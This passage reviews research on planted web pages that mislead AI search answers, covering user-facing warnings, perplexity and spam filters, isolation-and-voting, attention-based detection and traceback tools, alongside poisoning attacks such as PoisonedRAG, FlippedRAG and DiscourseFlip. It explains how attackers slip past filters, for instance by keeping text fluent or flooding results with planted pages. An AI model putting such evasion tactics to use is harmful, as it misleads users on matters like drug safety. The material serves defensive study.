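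Real use might produce larger effects, because these participants saw a single screenshot and had no decision to make. But the label's meaning was unclear. In interviews, one person took high confidence to mean the AI had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Others thought a percentage showed how much of the answer came from the source. By that definition, the false claim about Dravolin would score 100%, because it repeats D accurately.

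Displayed confidence can also make people trust an answer less overall, as Li and Aral found with their coloured marks.

A chatbot can also express doubt in its own wording. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park, 2025), a workshop paper, reports a pilot study of this with six people. Participants read answers to quiz questions and decided whether to accept each one. Half the answers were wrong, and some began with "I'm not sure". Each answer had a citation that either supported it or led to something unrelated.

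People opened the source for 70% of the answers that expressed doubt and 30% of the others. After opening it, they accepted 58% of answers with a matching citation and 16% of those with an unrelated one.

The effect on final decisions was much smaller. Doubtful wording reduced acceptance from 60% to 50% with unrelated citations, a drop of 6 answers out of 60, and from 63% to 57% with matching citations, a drop of 4 out of 60. The claim that doubtful wording helps most when citations don't match is therefore based on a difference of two answers.

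The published tables are also hard to reconcile. Together they imply that people who didn't open the source accepted nearly every answer with an unrelated citation, but only about 62% of answers with a matching one. Sohn and colleagues describe the findings as preliminary.

Even if a larger study confirmed the pilot's results, planted pages would remain a problem because they supply citations that match the answer. The pilot seems to have included wrong answers with supporting citations, the closest case to this, but the paper doesn't report results for them separately.

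### Warning about a biased ranking

Researchers tested warnings about manipulated search results well before AI answers became common. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, ran three experiments with 3,600 people in 39 countries. Participants read about the two main candidates for UK prime minister in 2015, David Cameron and Ed Miliband, and said whom they would vote for. They then used a mock search engine for up to 15 minutes and chose again. Everyone had access to the same 30 pages, but for some people the pages favouring one candidate came first.

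| What people saw | Increase in votes for the favoured candidate |
|---|---|
| Biased ranking, no alert | 39.0% |
| Banner naming the favoured candidate | 22.1% |
| Banner and a mark beside each result | 13.8% |

More specific warnings worked better, and people who saw them spent more time on lower-ranked results. Only a ranking that alternated between the candidates removed the effect completely.

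Noticing the bias wasn't enough to protect people. Without an alert, people who noticed the bias shifted further towards the favoured candidate than those who didn't, but among people shown an alert, those who noticed it shifted less. Perhaps people who noticed the slant on their own took it as a sign that the candidate was popular, whereas the alert presented it as a fault in the ranking.

The first experiment reproduced the team's earlier result with a new election, but no independent team appears to have retested the alerts or adapted them to AI answers. The alerts also relied on four people who had rated every page for bias, and a search service can't have people rate each new page about a supplement.

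Epstein and colleagues also describe an experiment by Ludolph and colleagues on searches about vaccination. General warnings about misleading information had little or no effect on people's knowledge and attitudes unless clear factual information came with them. A warning that "this answer may contain mistakes" would probably help the man with the Dravolin question less than a sentence from the regulator's leaflet.

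Alternating the results works well for an election, where both candidates have a claim to equal space, but less well for a drug interaction, where a supplement seller would get as much prominence as a regulator. The man would still learn that a warning exists, which the answer on his screen leaves out.

### Labelling publishers and showing disagreement

The two displays that seem best suited to planted pages are apparently untested in AI answers. The first is a label that tells readers who can publish on a site. The link to D could carry a note saying that the site accepts articles from outsiders, using publisher categories like those Mochizuki and colleagues used. The source icons in the experiment by Warren and colleagues showed where an answer came from but didn't rate the publishers.

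The other is a display that puts conflicting sources side by side. Warren and colleagues came closest to this when they added a sentence to some medical answers saying that not all the sources agreed. The sentence didn't identify which sources disagreed or what they said, and the published results don't isolate its effect.

Several experiments have changed how sources appear without showing any disagreement between them.

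- *Seeing to Think?* (2026) compared layouts such as a sidebar, a collapsible list and links that open on hovering. The layout had no significant effect on trust or confidence.
- *PaperTrail* (2026) matched each claim in an answer about research papers with its evidence. The 26 participants trusted the model less, but they didn't rely on it significantly less.
- *MetaCues* (2026) gave people cues meant to encourage critical thinking. Among 146 participants, the average number of sources clicked stayed between 2.5 and 2.8 whether or not they had the cues.

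These results suggest that rearranging links or encouraging people to think won't change much. Showing a contradiction is different because readers don't have to click anything to find it. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, where the articles had not been manipulated, passages shown beside the answer helped people catch most errors.

For the Dravolin question, the display could quote the regulator's warning next to the claim from D, since the system had already retrieved both. The system would have to detect the conflict, but it wouldn't have to determine which passage was false or whether anyone had planted it. Labelling one passage as coming from a medicines regulator and the other as coming from a site open to outsiders would help the man choose.

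This would fail if the regulator's site had blocked the AI, or if the seller's articles had pushed the leaflet out of the top five. It could also help attackers who only want to create doubt. For example, a company that wants people to question an official warning benefits when an AI presents its page as the other side of a debate.

Labels can have a commercial cost too. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites research in which people said they preferred detailed notes on how a news outlet had used AI. The notes led people to check sources more, but also reduced their trust and subscriptions.

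### How attackers and false alarms weaken warnings

Some signal has to trigger a warning, and attackers may be able to influence that signal. The red and green marks used the probability that the model gave to its own words. A model that copies a clear false statement from D is likely to give those words a high probability, so the statement might appear in green. A score based on how many sources agree has a similar weakness, because an attacker can publish a false claim on several sites.

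*Unspectacular Feed* draws on signalling theory, which separates signals that anyone can give from signals that are hard to fake. The marrowleaf seller can easily add a recent date or a line saying that a doctor reviewed the article. Getting the regulator to change its leaflet would be far harder, so a warning that compares the answer with the leaflet is more difficult to defeat.

Warnings can also make everything without a warning look safer, which researchers call the implied truth effect. According to the summary of earlier work in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), this effect persists even when people are told how the labels work. If attackers can run the check that triggers the warning, they can rewrite a page until no warning appears, which can make the page look safer.

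Green marks make this worse because they explicitly label a statement as likely to be right. In the car experiment, red marks alone helped nearly as much as both colours, so a designer could probably leave out the green ones and lose little of the benefit.

Where manipulation is rare, most warnings will be false alarms, and people learn to ignore them. This problem didn't arise in the experiments because bad answers were common. Half of the advice in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* was wrong, and every chatbot in the DISARM experiment was manipulative. Participants also used each display for only one session, so the results don't show whether people would still pay attention after a month.

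Smith and colleagues raise a different concern, that a warning system may reassure people that it is safe to keep using a manipulative chatbot. They suggest that for some questions it is better to direct people to a source other than AI. For example, an AI system could tell anyone who asks about combining a medicine with a supplement to call a pharmacist, whatever the retrieved pages contain. The system wouldn't need to detect manipulation, such as a false claim in D, to give this advice. People might come to ignore the advice too, and none of these experiments measured whether anyone would call.

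## Can software find the manipulated document for the user?

A company that runs an AI search service can see a lot that the man asking about Dravolin can't, including all five retrieved passages, their ranking and sometimes the model's internal activity. Researchers have built software that uses this information to look for pages like passage D before the model answers, while it answers or after somebody complains. Most of this software catches crude planted text far more reliably than a page that reads like an ordinary article.

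### Filtering out suspicious text

The simplest filters ignore what a passage claims and measure only how it is written. One common measure is perplexity, or how surprising a text is to a language model. The model reads the text and gives each word a probability based on the words before it. For a text of *n* words,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × sum of log *P*(word | earlier words)).

A perplexity of 30 means that the model's word predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 30 equally likely words. A passage stuffed with search terms scores higher than ordinary prose.

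Qian tested a filter that flags passages with a perplexity above 50, as about 5% of clean passages have. It caught 94% of the texts from the word-swapping attack, which averaged 847, and 79% of the *PoisonedRAG* texts. It caught only 9% of Qian's own fluent texts, hardly more than the 5% of clean passages it flagged by mistake. The fluent texts averaged 32, compared with 28 for clean ones. Qian had designed the attack to stay below 50, and any attacker who knows about the filter could do the same. GPT-4, when asked to spot planted passages, caught 14% of the fluent texts, but Qian doesn't report how many clean passages it flagged.

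Researchers disagree on whether *PoisonedRAG* texts have unusual perplexity. Qian measured an average of 413. Chen and colleagues found that their versions scored abnormally low, probably because a language model had written them, and Gong and colleagues found scores much like those of clean text. Each team produced its own planted texts, which may explain the differences. A filter that rejects only texts with high scores would miss both Chen's and Gong's versions. Rejecting texts with low scores as well could remove honest pages that people wrote with AI.

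The threshold is also hard to transfer between collections. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) set it at the highest perplexity among 1,000 clean texts. On Natural Questions, a collection of questions people had typed into Google, the filter missed every planted text from all nine attacks, but on HotpotQA it caught nearly all the texts from three of them.

Spam scores measure a different flaw, the overuse of words that help a page rank in search results. Chen and colleagues scored their own attack, *FlippedRAG*, which adds a short string of text to documents that already take a side.

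| Spam threshold | *PoisonedRAG* texts flagged | *FlippedRAG* texts flagged | Clean texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (lenient) | 68% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 98% | 25% | 7% |
| 0.1 (strict) | 100% | 77% | 42% |

*PoisonedRAG* puts a copy of the user's question in the planted text, which makes the text easy to catch. Keywords made up an average of 53% of each 20-word stretch in its texts, compared with 13% for *FlippedRAG* and 10% for clean texts. If one document in 100 were manipulated with *FlippedRAG*, only about 3% of the filter's warnings at a threshold of 0.2 would be right.

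An answer also draws on several documents, and the filter could wrongly flag any of them. With a 7.2% false alarm rate per document and five clean documents, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.928⁵, or 31%, if the errors are independent. A service that showed a warning whenever the filter flagged a document would put one on nearly a third of the answers that used five clean documents.

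Services can also try to keep planted text from ranking well. One way is to reword the user's question before searching, because an attacker may have tuned the text to a particular wording. This lowered the success rate of *FlippedRAG* from 63% to 40% and that of *PoisonedRAG* from 57% to 43%. Those tests covered only 30 topics, so a different result on one topic would change a rate by about 3 percentage points.

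### Asking each passage separately

A planted passage can mislead a model even when most of the other passages are genuine, for example by describing them as outdated. To prevent this, a system that uses isolation and voting gives the model one passage at a time, collects a separate answer from each, and returns the answer that most passages support. Passage D then can't affect how the model reads the regulator's leaflet, because the model never sees the two together.

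Suppose only D is manipulated in one case, while in another the seller has published two more articles that replace C and E.

| Passage | Answer when only D is manipulated | Answer when three passages are manipulated |
|---|---|---|
| A | Don't combine them | Don't combine them |
| B | Ask a pharmacist first | Ask a pharmacist first |
| C | No information about the combination | They are safe together |
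| D | They are safe together | They are safe together |
| E | Perhaps not, because one person felt dizzy | They are safe together |

With one manipulated passage, the result depends on how the software groups the answers. If it counts A, B and E as warnings, the warning wins three votes to one. If it treats "ask a pharmacist first" and "don't combine them" as different answers, each answer gets one vote and none has a majority. With three manipulated passages, the false answer wins under either grouping.

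Qian tested voting with only one planted passage per question, which should be the easy case. The table also shows the effect of two improvements to the ranking: combining keyword search with search by meaning, and using a second model to reread each passage alongside the question.

| Defence | Passages used | Attack success | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 57.5% | 1× |
| Isolation and voting | 5 | 38.2% | 5× |
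| Isolation and voting | 10 | 31.4% | 10× |
| Voting and improved ranking | 5 | 25.6% | 6× |
| Voting and improved ranking | 10 | 21.3% | 11× |

A single false passage among five could still win 38% of the time, probably because many honest passages, like C, are relevant to the subject but don't answer the question. One clear false answer can then beat several vague or differing ones.

Some of the remaining successful attacks may be measurement error. In a separate test, Qian planted passages that contained no false claim, and the scoring still counted 21.3% of the answers as successful attacks. The results also don't show how often the defended system gave the correct answer. That matters because voting can prevent a model from combining facts that appear on different pages.

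Voting is less suited to matters of opinion. It reduced the success rate of the *FlippedRAG* attack only from 53–63% to 40–47%. Chen and colleagues explain that a one-sided article contains many loaded words and phrases, while a false factual answer is usually a single name or date that other passages can outvote. Gong and colleagues left voting out of their tests because it favours the most common view in the results, which could make answers on divisive subjects more one-sided even without an attack.

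### Signals inside the model

Other methods examine the model's activity while it writes. A language model uses "attention", a set of weights that determine how much each earlier word contributes to the next one. In *When Context Bites*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that attention tends to concentrate on planted passages, and they built a detector, D-SCAN, based on this pattern.

D-SCAN adds up the attention that each passage receives and divides it by the passage's length, so that long passages don't automatically score higher. It then converts the results into shares, *w*, that add up to 1 and calculates their entropy, a measure of how evenly the attention is spread:

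entropy = −sum of (*w* × log *w*).

If each of the five Dravolin passages received 20% of the attention, the entropy would be 1.61, the maximum for five passages. If passage D received 80% and the others 5% each, the entropy would be 0.78. A simple classifier trained on clean and manipulated examples combines the entropy with similar measurements for single words.

The researchers tested D-SCAN on three collections of questions, replacing two of five passages with *PoisonedRAG* texts. They report AUC, the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen manipulated case a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1. D-SCAN's AUC was 0.83 to 0.93 when the model answered each question ten times, and 0.80 to 0.88 when it answered once. D-SCAN could also detect planted text when the model resisted the attack.

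Those are good results, but a much simpler method did nearly as well. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, scored 0.79 to 0.85 when asked to judge the cases directly. With one answer per question, D-SCAN led by only 0.01 to 0.03. Larger models did worse at this, and one with 30 billion parameters scored little better than chance.

The test questions probably also favoured D-SCAN. They required facts from more than one document, so an unmanipulated answer would spread the model's attention across several documents. Many everyday questions need only one good source. For example, a correct answer about Dravolin could rest almost entirely on the regulator's leaflet, and D-SCAN might wrongly flag it as an attack. Ren and colleagues say the method can also locate the planted document, but their published results measure only whether it detects an attack.

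Their experiments also support the concern that colouring probable words green could make a planted claim look reliable. When the passages were manipulated, the model gave higher probabilities to the words in its answers, and its answers varied less when it was asked the same question repeatedly.

### Influence spread over many questions

Filters and voting check the passages for one question at a time, but the *DiscourseFlip* attack spreads its influence over many related questions. Gong and colleagues tested several defences against it.

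One defence compared the retrieved documents with each other and lowered the rank of any that closely matched the question but had little in common with the other results. This reduced the share of questions for which the system retrieved a planted document from 63% to 41%, and the average shift in the answers' stance by 28%. In a separate test, rewording the questions reduced the shift by 23%. Perplexity filtering was largely ineffective because the planted documents were about as predictable as clean ones.

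Another defence rewrote every retrieved passage to remove emotional or persuasive wording while keeping its facts. This almost completely stopped a rival attack that relied on planted instructions, but it did much less against *DiscourseFlip*, which relies on evidence and reasoning. It would also do much less against passage D, because a neutral rewrite of "new studies found the combination safe" would keep that claim.

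The researchers also instructed the model to stay neutral on the subject that the attacker wanted to influence. With this instruction, *DiscourseFlip* still affected about 60% as many questions and shifted the answers' stance about 45% as much. The instruction may not apply when a question doesn't mention the subject. For example, if the subject is an AI bubble, a user might ask only whether Microsoft shares are overpriced. Extending the instruction to every related subject would counter more of the attack, but the system would also give evasive answers to ordinary questions about shares and company profits.

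The bias may be clear only when someone compares many answers. A selection of true facts about Microsoft can be reasonable in one answer, but consistently choosing negative facts across a hundred answers is suspicious. A company could look for such patterns in the answers its users receive, but a user who asks only one question can't.

### When a blocked attack leaves no correct answer

Most tests of defences count how often the system gives the attacker's answer. Dahal and Xiong (2026) show in *Prevented is Not Protected* how misleading this can be. For each question, they compared four answers, using clean or manipulated passages with the defence on or off, so they could count both the planted answers a defence removed and the new ones it introduced.

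On 100 HotpotQA questions with one planted passage each, a defence called TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 20 responses but introduced it into 20 others, so the number of responses containing it stayed at 60. Either the 20 removals or the unchanged total would be misleading on its own.

Both conclusions were wrong because the researchers had counted an answer as a successful attack whenever it contained the attacker's words. When they read the 40 changed answers, they found that 16 of the 20 removals were genuine, but only 6 of the 20 new cases endorsed the false claim. The other 14 mentioned the claim while questioning or rejecting it. A separate language model classified each answer by whether it endorsed the claim, which gave 35 successful attacks without TrustRAG and 11 with it.

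An answer such as "one site says the combination is safe, but the regulator warns against it" protects the man even though it contains the planted claim, so scoring answers by their words alone would penalise one of the most useful responses a system could give.

The researchers also tried telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence, but the share of answers that endorsed the planted claim rose from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions, according to the language-model judge. The answering model was Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, and newer models may follow such an instruction better. Still, this result is a reason to test even harmless-looking safety instructions before using them.

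One detector looked for unusual patterns in the passages' search scores. On HotpotQA, with one planted passage per question, it stopped 59 of the 60 answers that contained the attacker's claim. With five planted passages, it stopped none. It probably relied on the contrast between planted and genuine passages, which disappears when planted ones fill the results, so an attacker can defeat this kind of detector by planting more passages.

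When the detectors in this experiment find something suspicious, the system declines to answer. Dahal and Xiong count this separately from a correct answer, as most users would. Even a defence that writes a new answer, such as Guo's, often fails to produce the correct one.

Declining to answer would be a good result for the man with the Dravolin question if it led him to call a pharmacist, but a bad one if he took the lack of an answer to mean that nobody had found a problem. Some attackers also want the system to refuse. A company that wanted to keep people from reading a regulator's warning could publish a page suspicious enough to set off the detector, and the system would then withhold the warning along with the planted page.

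### Tracing a complaint back to a document

After an AI gives a suspect answer, traceback software tries to find the document that caused it, so that the company can remove the document before it misleads someone else.

An early system, RAGForensics, repeatedly retrieves small sets of documents and asks a language model which of them are planted. Zhang and colleagues compared it with their own system, RAGOrigin. Both need access to the collection that the AI searches, along with the question and the wrong answer, which would usually come from a user's complaint.

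RAGOrigin first narrows the search. If the system uses five passages per answer, RAGOrigin takes the documents in ranked order, five at a time, and has a model answer the question from each group. It stops when half the groups it has tried do not produce the wrong answer. For Dravolin, the first group contains D and produces the false claim. If the next five documents produce a warning instead, RAGOrigin stops with ten candidates.

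RAGOrigin then scores each candidate on how similar the document is to the question, how easily a language model could guess the question from the document, and how likely the wrong answer is, given the document. It puts the scores on a common scale, averages them, splits the candidates into two groups, and labels the higher-scoring group as planted.

| System | Candidates classified correctly: attacks that plant a false answer | Candidates classified correctly: attacks that make the system refuse |
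|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics | 95% to 99% | 22% to 58% |
| RAGOrigin | 98% to 100% | 97% to 100% |

These results are for Natural Questions and HotpotQA. RAGForensics did badly on the second type of attack because instructions in the planted texts misled the model meant to identify those texts. RAGOrigin also worked when users phrased the question differently from the attacker. Handling each complaint took about two seconds on a powerful computer and cost less than a tenth of a cent. Once the researchers removed the documents RAGOrigin identified, the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time.

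This is far better than the filters' results, largely because traceback starts with more information. A filter has to classify passage D as suspicious or not before anyone knows that its claim is false. RAGOrigin runs after the answer has been identified as wrong, so it only has to find which documents led to it.

Users can rarely supply that information, because they rarely notice when an answer is biased. The man who asked about Dravolin believes the answer, so he has no reason to complain. His pharmacist might object, but only if he mentions the supplement.

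The tests also used only wrong answers caused by planted documents. RAGOrigin's last step always produces a higher-scoring group, so after an ordinary mistake by the model, it would still label some documents as planted. Zhang and colleagues treat whether an attack took place as a separate problem. They also assume that users report honestly. A marrowleaf seller could report the correct warning about Dravolin as wrong, and the software would then look for the documents behind it, starting with the regulator's leaflet. So someone should check the facts before any document is removed.

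*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) presents RAGCharacter, a system that tries to find the exact words responsible for a suspect answer. It needs that answer and a log of the passages the model received, but not the correct answer or access to the model's internal activity. Like the remove-one-passage test, it hides text and reruns the question, but it goes on to hide sentences and phrases until it has narrowed the search to a short stretch of text.

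In one of their examples, a model wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia. One retrieved passage correctly names Canberra, another says that Sydney is the largest city but not the capital, and a third falsely says that Sydney is the capital. Searching for the word "Sydney" would lead to the accurate second passage first. Hiding each passage in turn shows that the answer depends on the third. The system then narrows the source down to the false sentence, and finally to a few words within it.

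If the false answer persists, RAGCharacter keeps the suspect words hidden and searches again, up to three times. It could then find a second article that makes the same claim, which removing one passage at a time would miss. Cui and Liu's limits allow nearly 30 reruns in each round, so the method is better suited to investigating complaints than to checking every answer.

They tested it with five attacks and six models, including GPT-5 mini, and report that, of the methods they compared, it struck the best balance between finding the planted words and wrongly flagging others. That precision would help when someone has tampered with a single sentence on the hospital pharmacy's page, because the company could exclude that sentence and keep the rest. For passage D, identifying the page is enough, because the seller wrote all of it.

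### What could appear on the screen

Most of this software doesn't tell the user when a filter drops a passage or a vote changes the answer. Some of the methods could show the user a message, but some messages would be more helpful than others.

| Method | A message it could support | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity or spam filter | "One source has features of spam." | Many false alarms, and fluent pages pass |
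| Isolation and voting | "One source says this is safe. Another warns against it." | Fails if planted pages fill the results |
| Attention-based detection | "This answer relies mainly on one review site." | Also true of many good answers |
| Traceback | "We have removed a source behind an answer you received." | Somebody has to report the answer first |

The message from isolation and voting is the easiest to act on, because it shows the user what the passages disagree about. The system already has a separate answer from each passage, so it could show the conflicting answers instead of discarding the ones that lose the vote. The message would also be useful when an honest page was wrong. Qian's fivefold running time is a lot to accept for every search, but a company could use the method only for subjects such as medicines and investments.

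A spam warning is much less helpful because it doesn't identify which claim to doubt. The message about relying on one review site is more informative, but the service could produce it more simply with the remove-one-passage test. That test would also avoid treating the model's attention as proof of what caused the answer.

The experiments on these methods scored the software on measures such as attack success and the share of planted documents it found. They don't show whether readers would understand the messages in the table or change a decision because of them.

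Traceback is the only one of these methods that could help people after they have read the answer. If the service logged the passages behind each answer, it could find everyone who had received the claim from D and send them a correction. A correction that reached the man taking Dravolin a week later might still arrive before the drug had built up to a dangerous level. But the service would have to keep a record of his questions about his medicines, and some users would reasonably refuse that.
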